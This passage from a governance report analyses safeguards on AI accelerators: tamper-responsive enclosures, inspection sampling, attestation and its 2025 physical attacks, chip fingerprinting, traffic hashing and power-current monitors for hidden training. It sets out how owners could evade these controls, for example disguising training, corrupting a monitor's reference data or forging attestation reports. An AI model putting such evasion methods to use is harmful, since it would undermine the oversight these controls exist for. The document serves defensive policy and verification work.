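| Chip | Technicians can replace everything around the chip | None | 1 |
| Board | A faulty board goes to an authorised workshop | One accelerator may work without the other | 2 |
| Tray | Technicians swap the whole tray | Up to three accelerators may still work | 4 |
| Rack | Replacing a tray breaks the boundary | The other 71 accelerators can share the work | 72 |
| Building | Technicians work normally, under guards and cameras | Ample | All of them |

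Petrie and Aarne suggest that a large enclosure could contain more accelerators than it needs, much as solid-state drives have spare memory. Spares work better in Nvidia's racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, because one failed chip in a grid disrupts the routes between others.

Suppose 5% of accelerators fail permanently each year. This is plausible because GPU and memory faults in the Llama 3 training run came to about 8% a year, though some of those GPUs would have recovered. If nobody could open a 72-accelerator rack for three years, about ten accelerators would fail, and the owner could be 95% sure of having at least 57 still working at the end. An owner who used every accelerator until it failed would lose an average of 7% of the rack's capacity over the three years.

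Sealed trays would avoid most of this loss. Nvidia says technicians can replace Rubin trays without stopping the rack's work, and the trays have no internal cables to disconnect. A technician could put in a spare sealed tray and send the faulty one to a workshop that both sides trust. The connections between trays would be outside the sealed enclosures, so they would need encryption. The Rubin rack already encrypts these connections, but an outside party would need assurance about who controls the keys.

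If every enclosure has the same false-trip rate, sealing whole racks instead of single accelerators doesn't change the average loss. With 72 accelerators per rack, there are one seventy-second as many false trips, but each one stops 72 times as many accelerators. In practice, a rack has more wall to monitor and more openings, so it would probably have more false trips than a chip-sized enclosure.

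### Missed intrusions and false trips

Every sensor needs a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. With a lower threshold, the sensor detects more intrusions but also produces more false alarms from random variation.

Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second. Its readings vary randomly in a bell curve, and an intrusion shifts them by eight standard deviations, or eight times the typical random variation. The sensor has only one reading in which to detect the intrusion.

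| Threshold, in standard deviations | Intrusions missed | False trips a year among 100,000 enclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 3,100 |
| 6.5 | 6.7% | 130 |
| 7 | 16% | 4 |

The threshold has to be this high because a sensor takes 31.5 million readings a year, and any one of them could trigger a false alarm. Real sensors may produce more false alarms than the table suggests, because vibration and changing workloads can cause more extreme readings than a bell curve predicts.

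A false-trip rate of 0.1% a year would give 100 false trips a year among 100,000 enclosures. If each one only paused a machine, operators would hardly notice, because a cluster with a failure every 18 minutes already has about 29,000 failures a year. If each false trip destroyed an accelerator, the owner would lose 0.1% of its accelerators a year, far fewer than it would lose to ordinary faults.

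The greater danger is that guards stop believing the alarm. *Locks and Alarms*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, points out that a burglar can defeat an alarm by persuading the guards that it is unreliable. If the site had one real intrusion a year alongside its 100 false trips, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. An intruder could make the guards trust the alarm even less by setting off more false alarms beforehand.

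Requiring two of three sensors to agree, which also makes sabotage harder, improves both error rates. If each sensor independently makes an error with probability *p*, the vote is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year and misses 5% of intrusions. Voting reduces the chance of a false trip to about 0.03% and the share of missed intrusions to about 0.7%. The site of 100,000 would then have about 30 false trips a year, instead of 1,000 with single sensors. This assumes that an alarm stays set all year. If each sensor reset after an hour, two independent false alarms would almost never coincide.

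The benefit depends on the sensors' false alarms having unrelated causes. If one in ten false alarms came from something that affected all three sensors at once, such as a power disturbance, the false-trip rate would be 0.12%, four times the rate with unrelated causes.

### Faults that affect every device

Independent false trips stop a few machines at a time, but a shared fault could stop the whole site. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year that one fault would permanently disable all 100,000 accelerators. The average loss would be 1,000 accelerators a year, ten times the 100 lost to independent false trips at an annual rate of 0.1%, and all 100,000 would fail at once.

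Card terminals are a useful comparison because shops depend on large numbers of similar devices with built-in security. On 7 December 2014, several thousand older Hypercom terminals in the United States stopped working. Krebs on Security (2014) reports that the cause was an expired cryptographic certificate, a signed file that authenticates a key until a fixed date. Some merchants feared that hackers were responsible. Accelerators from one production batch could fail the same way if their certificates all expired on the same date. Varying the dates and issuing warnings months ahead would limit the damage.

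Recovery can be slow if a broken device cannot install its own repair. When card terminals failed across Germany in May 2022, The Local (2022) reported that the manufacturer still had no working update in sight after several days. The supermarket chain Aldi Nord could quickly begin replacing its terminals with a newer model because it had already planned the change. A data centre could not replace 100,000 accelerators as quickly, because none keeps that many spares.

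AI clusters have already had trouble with shared firmware. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures at Meta to a firmware bug that left drives unable to store new data. An operator can reduce this risk by installing an update on 1% of machines first and waiting. But if the update fixes a security flaw, attackers could use that flaw on the other 99% during the wait.

Licensing makes chips depend on another shared service. In January 2018 an outage at the payment company Verifone left shops, taxis and football stadiums in Britain and France unable to take cards (Slawson, 2018, *Verifone back online after outage on card machines*). An outage at a licensing service would affect chips more gradually, because each could run until its current licence expired.

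Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a seven-day licence that is renewed only when it expires, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. An eight-hour outage that blocked renewals would stop about 5% of the chips. A training job that needed all 100,000 would stop almost at once, because a licence would expire every six seconds. If licences were renewed two days early, an outage of up to two days would stop none of the chips. However, a chip could also run for two days after a regulator refused to renew its licence.

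The service would also have a backlog to clear afterwards. With twice its normal capacity, it would need a day to catch up after a one-day outage. It should handle chips close to expiry first.

Heat could also trigger many sensors at once. A heat wave would be a particular problem for a site that relies on outside air to cool its water. A cooling failure could heat the hardware much faster. If a Rubin tray contained the equivalent of 20 kg of copper and 2 kg of water, and its coolant stopped while the boards drew full power, it would warm from 45°C to 88°C in just over a minute. Some Thales security modules register tampering at 88°C, according to Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes*. In practice an accelerator should slow down or shut off sooner, but the designer has to make sure that this ordinary protection always acts before the tamper response.

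### Dead batteries, cold and transport

IBM warns that its 4769 security module, which is already on sale, erases its device key and becomes permanently inoperable if anything triggers one of its sensors, even by accident. Removing battery power has the same effect. The manual therefore sets limits for handling, including a temperature between −34°C and 60°C in transit and at least 1°C in storage. An unheated warehouse in winter could be too cold.

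Thales uses more gradual responses. By default, the modules described in Thales' *Tamper Events* halt if someone opens the case or removes the card, or if the temperature or voltage goes too far out of range. A security officer can then clear the alarm without losing the stored keys. Milder temperature changes produce only a warning, which clears itself. If the battery is dead or missing, the module wipes its contents and the owner has to restore them from a backup.

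The Thales approach suits a data centre much better, because staff there handle equipment every day and have often pressed emergency power-off buttons by mistake. If the safeguard had to work against the data centre's owner, an outside authority would have to take over the security officer's role.

There is little field evidence on how often these devices erase themselves by accident. Anderson's dead eBay modules suggest that transport can ruin them, but manufacturers do not appear to publish figures. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the 0.1% rate in the example above is realistic.

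Batteries also need replacing, and the engineers who came to do this were a weak point in the bank modules Anderson studied. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two layers of batteries. Staff could replace a large battery outside the enclosure while a small one inside kept the sensors working. If nobody restored the outer battery within a set time, the device would trigger its tamper response.

A tamper alarm can also look like an ordinary breakdown. When a Thales module detects tampering, it resets its hardware, and the host computer registers only a failed connection. Someone has to restart the module to find the cause. In Meta's cluster, faults in devices on the same type of connection caused 18% of interruptions, and automatic systems removed the affected servers. Such a system could easily treat a real intrusion as a faulty card. The enclosure should therefore report alarms over a separate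 connection with its own power.

### What it would cost

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers might accept extra costs of up to 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from senior decision-makers. For a $40,000 accelerator, these limits would be $400 to $800, $2,000 and $8,000.

The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that the liquid-cooling hardware for a Rubin rack will cost about $55,710, up 12% from the previous generation, according to TechRadar. That is $774 for each of the 72 accelerators. To stay within 2%, an enclosure with its sensors, battery and guarantee processor could cost only about as much as the cooling hardware. Development would add little if enough customers shared the cost. At $100 million, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range, it would add $100 per accelerator if spread across a million accelerators.

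Running costs depend mainly on repairs. The table gives an illustrative budget for 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, housed in trays that inspectors can reseal. It uses IBM's repair rates and assumes that each inspection costs $1,000 and keeps a server idle for three days.

| Expense over three years | Share of the accelerators' price |
|---|---|
| Enclosures at $400 per accelerator | 1% |
| Inspections after repairs | 0.2–0.6% |
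| Servers idle while they wait for an inspector | 0.2–0.5% |
| Accelerators destroyed by false trips, at 0.1% a year | 0.3% |

The total is about 2%, close to the limit for ordinary use. A rack that nobody could open would save the cost of inspections, but its 7% average loss of capacity would exceed even the 5% limit for regulated use. The $400 enclosure price is the least certain figure, because nobody sells an enclosure for an accelerator. At $2,000 each, the enclosures alone would reach the 5% limit.

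## Checking that a safeguard is genuine and intact

The inspectors in that budget would check whether anyone had opened a tray. Someone also has to check that the safeguard inside was sound when it left the factory. The owner fears a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to spy on the accelerators or shut them down. The outside party, such as a regulator or a rival government, fears a bypass, a hidden way for the owner to run the accelerators without the safeguard.

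Anyone who helps to design or make the device could plant a flaw in it. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that helps design an enclosure and leaves it open to one particular kind of laser attack. They also imagine a state that plants a flaw in its rival's devices, causing unpredictable errors that slow the rival's AI research. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

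### Publishing the design

A published design lets both sides look for the flaws they fear. The guarantee processor's makers could publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. *Part III* of the flexHEG reports (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests building on existing open projects, such as the security chip designs OpenTitan and Caliptra, and seL4, which is the core of an operating system.

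Publishing a safeguard's design does not rule out a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival governments design the device together and justify every choice to each other, so that an unjustified choice would stand out.

This should work better for the processor than for the enclosure. Engineers can prove mathematically that a small circuit or program meets its specification, but they have no comparable proof that a casing will resist every tool. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the enclosure may need a completely new joint design.

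### Comparing finished chips with the design

The factory might not follow the published design. To check, inspectors could choose finished chips at random, image their circuits and compare the images with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000 and imaging at least some of those. If someone slipped 1,000 bad chips into production, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

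1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

(Their footnote labels this formula as the chance that none is sampled, but they interpret the 63% correctly.) With 3,000 bad chips, the chance of sampling at least one rises to 95%, and with 100 it falls to about 10%. The sample could therefore expose a bypass meant for a large secret training run, but it would probably miss one that affects only a few chips and is meant for stealing a model.

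Imaging can detect only visible flaws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of chip verification techniques, which concluded that no single one gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary might alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors or substitute a different piece of silicon inside the package, and no later update could repair either change.

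Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the safeguard's logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The user can also arrange the same logic in many ways, so a saboteur at the factory would have trouble knowing which part of the chip to alter.

### Processors from rival makers

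Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor that follows the same specification. Both processors would check every decision, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A bypass in one processor would then fail, because the other's output would not match. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the result, as long as the blocs were not working together.

However, this arrangement would let either bloc stop the other's accelerators by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority. A single dishonest maker could then neither permit forbidden work nor block permitted work, but any two working together could do both. The blocs would have to find a third maker that neither controlled.

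Both arrangements need an enclosure that everyone trusts, because an intruder could otherwise tamper with the circuit that compares the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each built by a different bloc. They suggest that raising the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price would not rule this out. That is optimistic, since they had estimated 5% as the limit for regulated use. Each extra layer would also make cooling harder.

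It might be cheaper for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's accelerators. The builder would have good reason to make them strong, and the owner could keep the builder away from the machines, so the builder would find it hard to exploit a hidden weakness. This arrangement would not work for the guarantee processor, because a flaw in its licensing system might let the builder restrict the owner's chips.

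### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose a series of checks on how guarantee processors are made:

1. Manufacturing machines produce only the agreed design unless an international body authorises a change.
2. Cameras and staff from each bloc watch the production line.
3. Chips go to randomly assigned test sites, run by someone other than the manufacturer.
4. Finished devices travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.
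5. Testers take a random sample, try to break into the devices to see whether they disable themselves, and image some of the chips.
6. Each customer receives a random mix of devices.

The last step is cheap and very useful. If a government got 1,000 bad chips into a production run of a million and then bought 100,000 accelerators, it would receive only about 100 of the bad chips and might not know which they were.

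Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version of this system would make production harder to attack than other parts of the safeguard. This is plausible, though nobody has tried such a system. Its main gap is that it would miss a flaw in the agreed design, because every chip would contain the flaw and still pass any test that compared it with the design.

### Opponents who hide and opponents who don't

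A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to avoid detection, while an overt adversary is willing to break them openly. Petrie and Aarne consider four scenarios that need different levels of protection.

| Scenario | Opponent | What it might do | Is tamper evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company acting covertly | Use a few trusted employees to alter a few devices, or exploit a software flaw and call it an accident | Usually, with random inspections |
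| Treaty verification | A government acting covertly | Assign hundreds of specialists, perhaps to exploit a flaw it planted in the design | Yes, if inspectors find the traces in time |
| Treaty enforcement | A government that may break the treaty openly | Assign thousands of specialists to remove the safeguard from all its accelerators | No |
| Theft of models | Outsiders or a rogue employee | Compromise a single device | No, because the thief would already have the model |

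A company that cheats has to keep the group involved small, because any of them might talk. That group can still be larger than one might expect. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests.

Tamper evidence works against a covert adversary by making cheating a bad bet. If cheating would gain the adversary *G*, getting caught would cost it *L*, and the chance of detection is *P*, cheating pays only if

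*G* > *P* × *L*.

Inspectors can raise *P*, and governments can raise *L* by threatening penalties. An overt adversary has already decided to accept the penalty, so a broken seal only confirms a violation that is already known, and only a self-disabling enclosure could stop the adversary.

A government can also change from one kind of adversary to the other overnight by withdrawing from a treaty. Nobody could then add a self-disabling mechanism to the machines it already had, so negotiators who might want enforcement later would have to include the mechanism from the start.

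Petrie and Aarne argue that a safeguard is sufficient if it makes cheating not worthwhile for most opponents. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made secret violations less attractive without perfect verification. The example is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

### How many devices to inspect

Inspectors can't open every enclosure, so they have to choose a sample. Let *f* be the share of devices that the owner has tampered with, and *d* the chance that an inspector notices when examining one of them. A randomly chosen device has a chance *f* of being a bad one, so a single inspection exposes the tampering with probability *fd* and fails to with probability 1 − *fd*. If *n* inspections are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

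*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If the owner has tampered with 1% of the devices and inspectors always notice tampering when they examine an affected device, 300 random inspections have a 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, chance of finding at least one case. If inspectors notice only half the time, they need 600 inspections for the same chance. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/(*fd*) inspections, where *f* is the fraction of devices tampered with and *d* is the probability that inspectors notice tampering on an affected device.

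| Share tampered with | Inspections needed if inspectors always notice | If they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as the sample is a small part of it. Three hundred inspections work as well for a million accelerators as for 100,000. At two hours each, the inspections would take ten inspectors about a week and a half.

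The formula is much less helpful against theft. If someone has tampered with one accelerator in 100,000, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

It also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success, but inspectors who don't know about a technique will miss it every time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would always notice the owner's method and a 50% chance that they never would. The average value of *d* is still 0.5, but even an unlimited number of inspections would have only a 50% chance of finding the tampering. Johnston's low-cost attacks on seals make this a serious concern. Using two or three different kinds of seal would probably help more than doubling the sample.

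Inspectors should choose devices at random because an owner who could predict the choice would tamper only with the others. They should draw the serial numbers themselves from a list the owner has already handed over, and reveal the selection only on site. Otherwise the owner might have time to move or repair a selected machine.

### "Lost" devices and unregistered chips

An owner could also claim that a selected device is missing. Suppose the owner has tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators and reports each of them as lost when an inspector asks for it. A sample of 300 would include three on average. If the inspectors replaced each missing device with another, they would never find a tampered device. If they treated every missing device as a failed inspection, they would still have a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

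False reports of broken devices are hard to detect because honest owners also have devices that fail. If 5% of accelerators fail permanently each year, a site with 100,000 of them would discard 5,000, and an owner who falsely reported another 1,000 as broken would raise the apparent failure rate only to 6%. Aarne and Petrie therefore want owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They also suggest that devices log when they are on or off, so that owners have to explain any gap during which someone could have opened them.

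All of this depends on the register of owners and locations that flexHEG's designers expect to need, because inspectors can't sample machines they don't know about. Besides the chips with no known owner, many chips have a known owner but no known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing just 15% of frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. They cite an estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

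### What attestation proves

Even with a complete register, an inspector has to confirm that the machine on the bench is the one on the list, since anyone can move a label. Attestation does this digitally, roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret, from which the chip derives a private attestation key. The manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
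2. The person checking the machine sends it a nonce.
3. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash together with the nonce.
4. The checker verifies the signature and the certificate, then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

Cloud companies use attestation with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor where a program can run without the computer's operator seeing its data. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that such an environment can produce signed evidence that it ran the customer's code. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on similar records of how a developer trained a model.

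A signed report is reliable evidence only if the signing key stays secret. An owner who extracts the key can put a valid signature on a false report about any software.

### The attacks of 2025

In 2025 university researchers demonstrated three cheap attacks that let people with physical access to a server defeat these protections. Each attack used a small device attached to the server's memory.

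| Attack | Researchers | What it affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel's SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, on newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers extracted SGX's attestation key. KU Leuven says Battering RAM exposes a fundamental weakness in cloud hardware.

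TEE.fail matters most for AI because, according to SecurityWeek, attackers could use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs and run AI work without protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the team also forged an Intel report containing nonsensical software measurements, and the report passed verification at the highest trust level. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to that article and three according to Schneier's post. It also requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a data centre already has.

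The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It also said that an optional setting on newer processors gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack of that name. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope and announces no fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on another physical attack, which researchers from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Lübeck reported.

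AMD has issued firmware updates to block at least one other attack that requires physical access, even though it considered the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the updates, which date from December 2025.

Firmware cannot fix the weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the affected processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an eavesdropper can look for patterns. Changing this requires redesigning the processor's encryption circuits. An earlier consumer version of SGX varied its encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

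Attackers don't always need physical access either. Tom's Hardware reports that a 2026 attack called Fabricked let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports using only software, with a 100% success rate.

### Proving who holds the machine

Physical attacks work, so several new schemes are meant to prove that the machine is somewhere safe. AMD can issue special attestation keys to cloud companies, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate for each of its machines. Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, extends this idea to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. The organisation vouching for the machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the checker compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. In Sakurai's tests this added about five milliseconds.

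These schemes suit a bank that trusts Google's physical security but wants to confirm that its program is running in Google's building. They don't protect against an owner who attacks the hardware, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines. An inspectorate could use the same kind of certificate to mark machines it had checked, and cancel the certificate if a seal broke. But the certificate would not show what had happened to a machine since the last visit.

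A guarantee processor could avoid the weakness behind the 2025 attacks by keeping its keys in memory inside the chip, under a sensing cover like the one Immler's group built.

### Recognising a chip by its timing

Inspectors might also identify a chip without relying on a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, May 2026) describes a method that uses tiny manufacturing differences, which affect how quickly different parts of a GPU reach a shared counter. A program makes the parts race to increase the counter and records the order in which they succeed. The inspector supplies a random number, called a seed, that changes the details of each race, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

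One experiment tested 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, running each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. Because the sample was small, the true accuracy with two runs could be as low as 98.5%. At that rate, a check of 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500.

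The fingerprints might also change as a GPU ages, heats up or moves to another building, but Tee and Happel have not yet tested this. Registering a chip could also be slow, because each seed works only once and the test used eight runs per seed to build the reference. At 2.9 seconds a run, recording enough seeds for one check a day over five years would take almost 12 hours per chip.

Tee and Happel want to use the fingerprints to verify a chip's location by measuring how long the answer takes to arrive. This requires very consistent timing. If an owner could make the 2.9-second calculation 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 km through optical fibre and back. The method also requires that the owner cannot simulate the chip, which nobody has established yet.

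A matching fingerprint identifies the chip that answered but does not show that the enclosure around it is intact. Inspectors could therefore check the fingerprint instead of the serial number, but they would still need to inspect the enclosure.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Some checks require no trust in the accelerator or its keys. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed putting a device on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data. Later the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. Altered data would produce a different hash. The facility would then repeat the declared work and check whether it gave the same results.

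The two sides would not have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light, would let the operator see exactly what the device sent to the verifier. The device would smooth the timing of the traffic and replace certain technical fields with random numbers, because an operator could hide messages in the timing or the fields. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers, so neither could choose them.

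The inspection formula also applies here. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The design would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not prevent the work itself. An operator who trained a secret model would also have trouble using it to serve customers, because its answers would differ from those the verifier got by rerunning the declared model. This check requires repeating AI calculations very closely, which is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. The verifier also has to watch the building for hidden connections, and the operator has to store an enormous amount of data. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration device, but they expect a small team would need a few months to do so.

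### Measuring the supply current

A sensor around an accelerator's power cable can reveal secret work as it happens. GPUs already report their own power use, but the operator's software reads those figures and could falsify them. A sensor owned by the verifier avoids this problem.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They used labelled recordings to teach a program to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and other work. Training is easiest to recognise when the model updates its parameters, because the GPU spends that time moving data and draws less power.

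*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learns to recognize only the operator's permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 930 of five seconds each, plus 680 of disguised training | 23.4 hours |
| Main result | 97% classified correctly, for models the program had not seen | All 188 hidden training episodes detected, typically within three seconds |
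| Detection of disguised training | At least 99% for three strategies and 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | At least 99.9% of five-second windows, across five strategies |
| False alarms | None from the added rule, by design | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work |

The 98% for the fourth strategy is less impressive than it looks, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the added rule with that strategy in mind. A new strategy might again evade half the checks. However, disguise slowed training by 28–69%.

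Kimpson's results are better, but he used a model with only 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1. He also did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it. The false-alarm rate would also be a problem at scale, since at the same rate 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Because a large training run lasts for weeks, an inspector could limit investigations to GPUs that keep raising alarms.

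The greatest weakness of Kimpson's method is its reference, the recordings of permitted work. In one test, the monitor learned from one kind of permitted work but set its alarm threshold using two. This made the threshold too high, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. The verifier can check for this fault by running real training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of such training and the faulty one 0.17%. But if the operator has deliberately corrupted the reference, the monitor can pass this test and still miss disguised training, so the verifier would have to supervise the recording closely.

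Both studies used a single H200 with a separate power cable. Nvidia's Rubin trays have no internal cables, so a sensor might have to go on the tray's power input, where it would measure four accelerators at once. Nobody appears to have tested whether hidden training on one of the four would still be detectable. The sensors would also need tamper protection, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

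A verifier could detect hidden training with working sensors on only some of the accelerators. If the training used 1% of them, 300 randomly placed sensors would have a 95% chance of finding it, assuming each sensor always detects training on its own accelerator. The operator must not know which accelerators have sensors, so the verifier could fit every machine with an identical sealed case and leave most of the cases empty.

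## Who controls the switch, and what law and industry accept

A monitor that detects forbidden training achieves little unless someone has the authority to stop the machines. That authority could belong to the owner, the chip's maker, one government or a group of governments. Any of them could make a mistake, have its keys stolen, refuse to act or abuse its power.

If the holder refuses to act, a licensed chip stops, but a chip that stops only on command keeps running. In the table, the owner is assumed to have an ordinary off-switch and the other holders to issue licences.

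| Holder | Mistake | Stolen keys | Refusal | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Stops one owner's machines | Intruders control one owner's machines | A dangerous model keeps running | The owner runs forbidden work |
| Maker | Could stop chips at every customer | Intruders can license smuggled chips | Customers lose the use of chips they bought | The maker demands extra fees or favours some customers |
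| One government | Could stop chips in many countries | Intruders can license smuggled chips | Foreign owners lose the use of their chips | The government uses licences as political leverage |
| Several governments | Takes effect only if enough members make it | Intruders need keys from several members | A large enough minority can block renewals | A large enough coalition can act against the rest |

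### Owners and makers

Owners know best what their machines are doing. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a remote shutdown could hurt people. Most safeguard designs for AI chips are meant for data centres, but hospitals and airports rely on data centres too. Owner control is enough to stop a misbehaving model, because the owner wants the switch to work, but it cannot stop a smuggler or hold a government to a treaty.

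Chip makers already have some power to disable their chips. Nvidia, for example, signs the firmware for its chips and could in principle release a version that disables them. Customers could refuse to install that version, whereas a licence would expire without their consent. The maker also understands the hardware, so it could probably repair a faulty licensing system faster than a government could.

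A company that sells chips has little reason to cut off a paying customer. It also has to obey its home government, so a foreign buyer may see little difference between a switch held by Nvidia and one held by the US government.

### One government

Only a government can punish a company for running chips without permission, and in a democracy the courts can overturn its orders. Some supporters argue that safeguards would allow more trade. An earlier text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Select Committee on China, suggests that detecting smuggling better could let officials relax some export rules and approve larger shipments to partner countries. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the think tank CNAS, argues that on-chip controls don't need secret monitoring of users or backdoors.

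Foreign owners would still depend on a government they did not elect, which could withhold licences during an unrelated trade dispute. Licences could also lapse by accident. The US government shutdown in October and November 2025 lasted 43 days. If a licensing office had closed for that long, every chip with a seven-day licence would have stopped within the first week. Congress could exempt the office from shutdowns, or the office could issue longer licences, but longer licences would also give smugglers more time before their chips stopped.

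### Several governments

The flexHEG designers propose sharing control so that no single government can change the rules. Licences could work the same way. If *k* of *n* governments must sign each licence, any *k* of them can license a chip and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. With five governments and a threshold of three, it takes three to license a chip and three to block it. Raising the threshold to four would make it harder for a coalition to license forbidden work, but it would also let any two governments stop everyone's chips by withholding their signatures.

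Control of the switch is harder to share between two rivals alone. If both must sign each license, either can stop the other's chips. If one signature is enough, each can license its own chips, and the switch restrains neither. A third member could break the tie, but both rivals would have to trust it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a guaranteed minimum speed, which would limit the harm from a veto. But a minimum high enough to protect ordinary services might also allow forbidden work. At a minimum of 20% of full speed, a country with 100,000 H100s would keep the equivalent of 20,000, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Rivals who cannot agree on a threshold or a minimum could settle for inspections.

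### What Nvidia and China object to

Nvidia mainly objects that a hard-wired kill switch would be a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one flaw cannot disable a whole system. A flaw in the silicon would also last as long as the chip. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

This objection is strongest against a command that stops chips immediately, because an intruder who learned to send it could stop all of them. Licences expire more gradually, and a quorum would force intruders to steal several keys. But neither would help if the licensing circuit had a flaw, because every chip with that circuit would share the flaw.

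Nvidia's statement is about controls that disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". Buyers would know about the mechanisms in the published designs, because the makers would have no reason to hide them. Consent is more doubtful, since buyers who need the fastest chips may have no other supplier. In the statement, Nvidia favours software tools that customers use willingly. It has since moved partly away from that position by requiring overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, though the tool only monitors chips.

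Nvidia also has a commercial interest in looser rules. In 2025 it led lobbying, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). This interest is a good reason to check the company's arguments, but it does not show that they are wrong.

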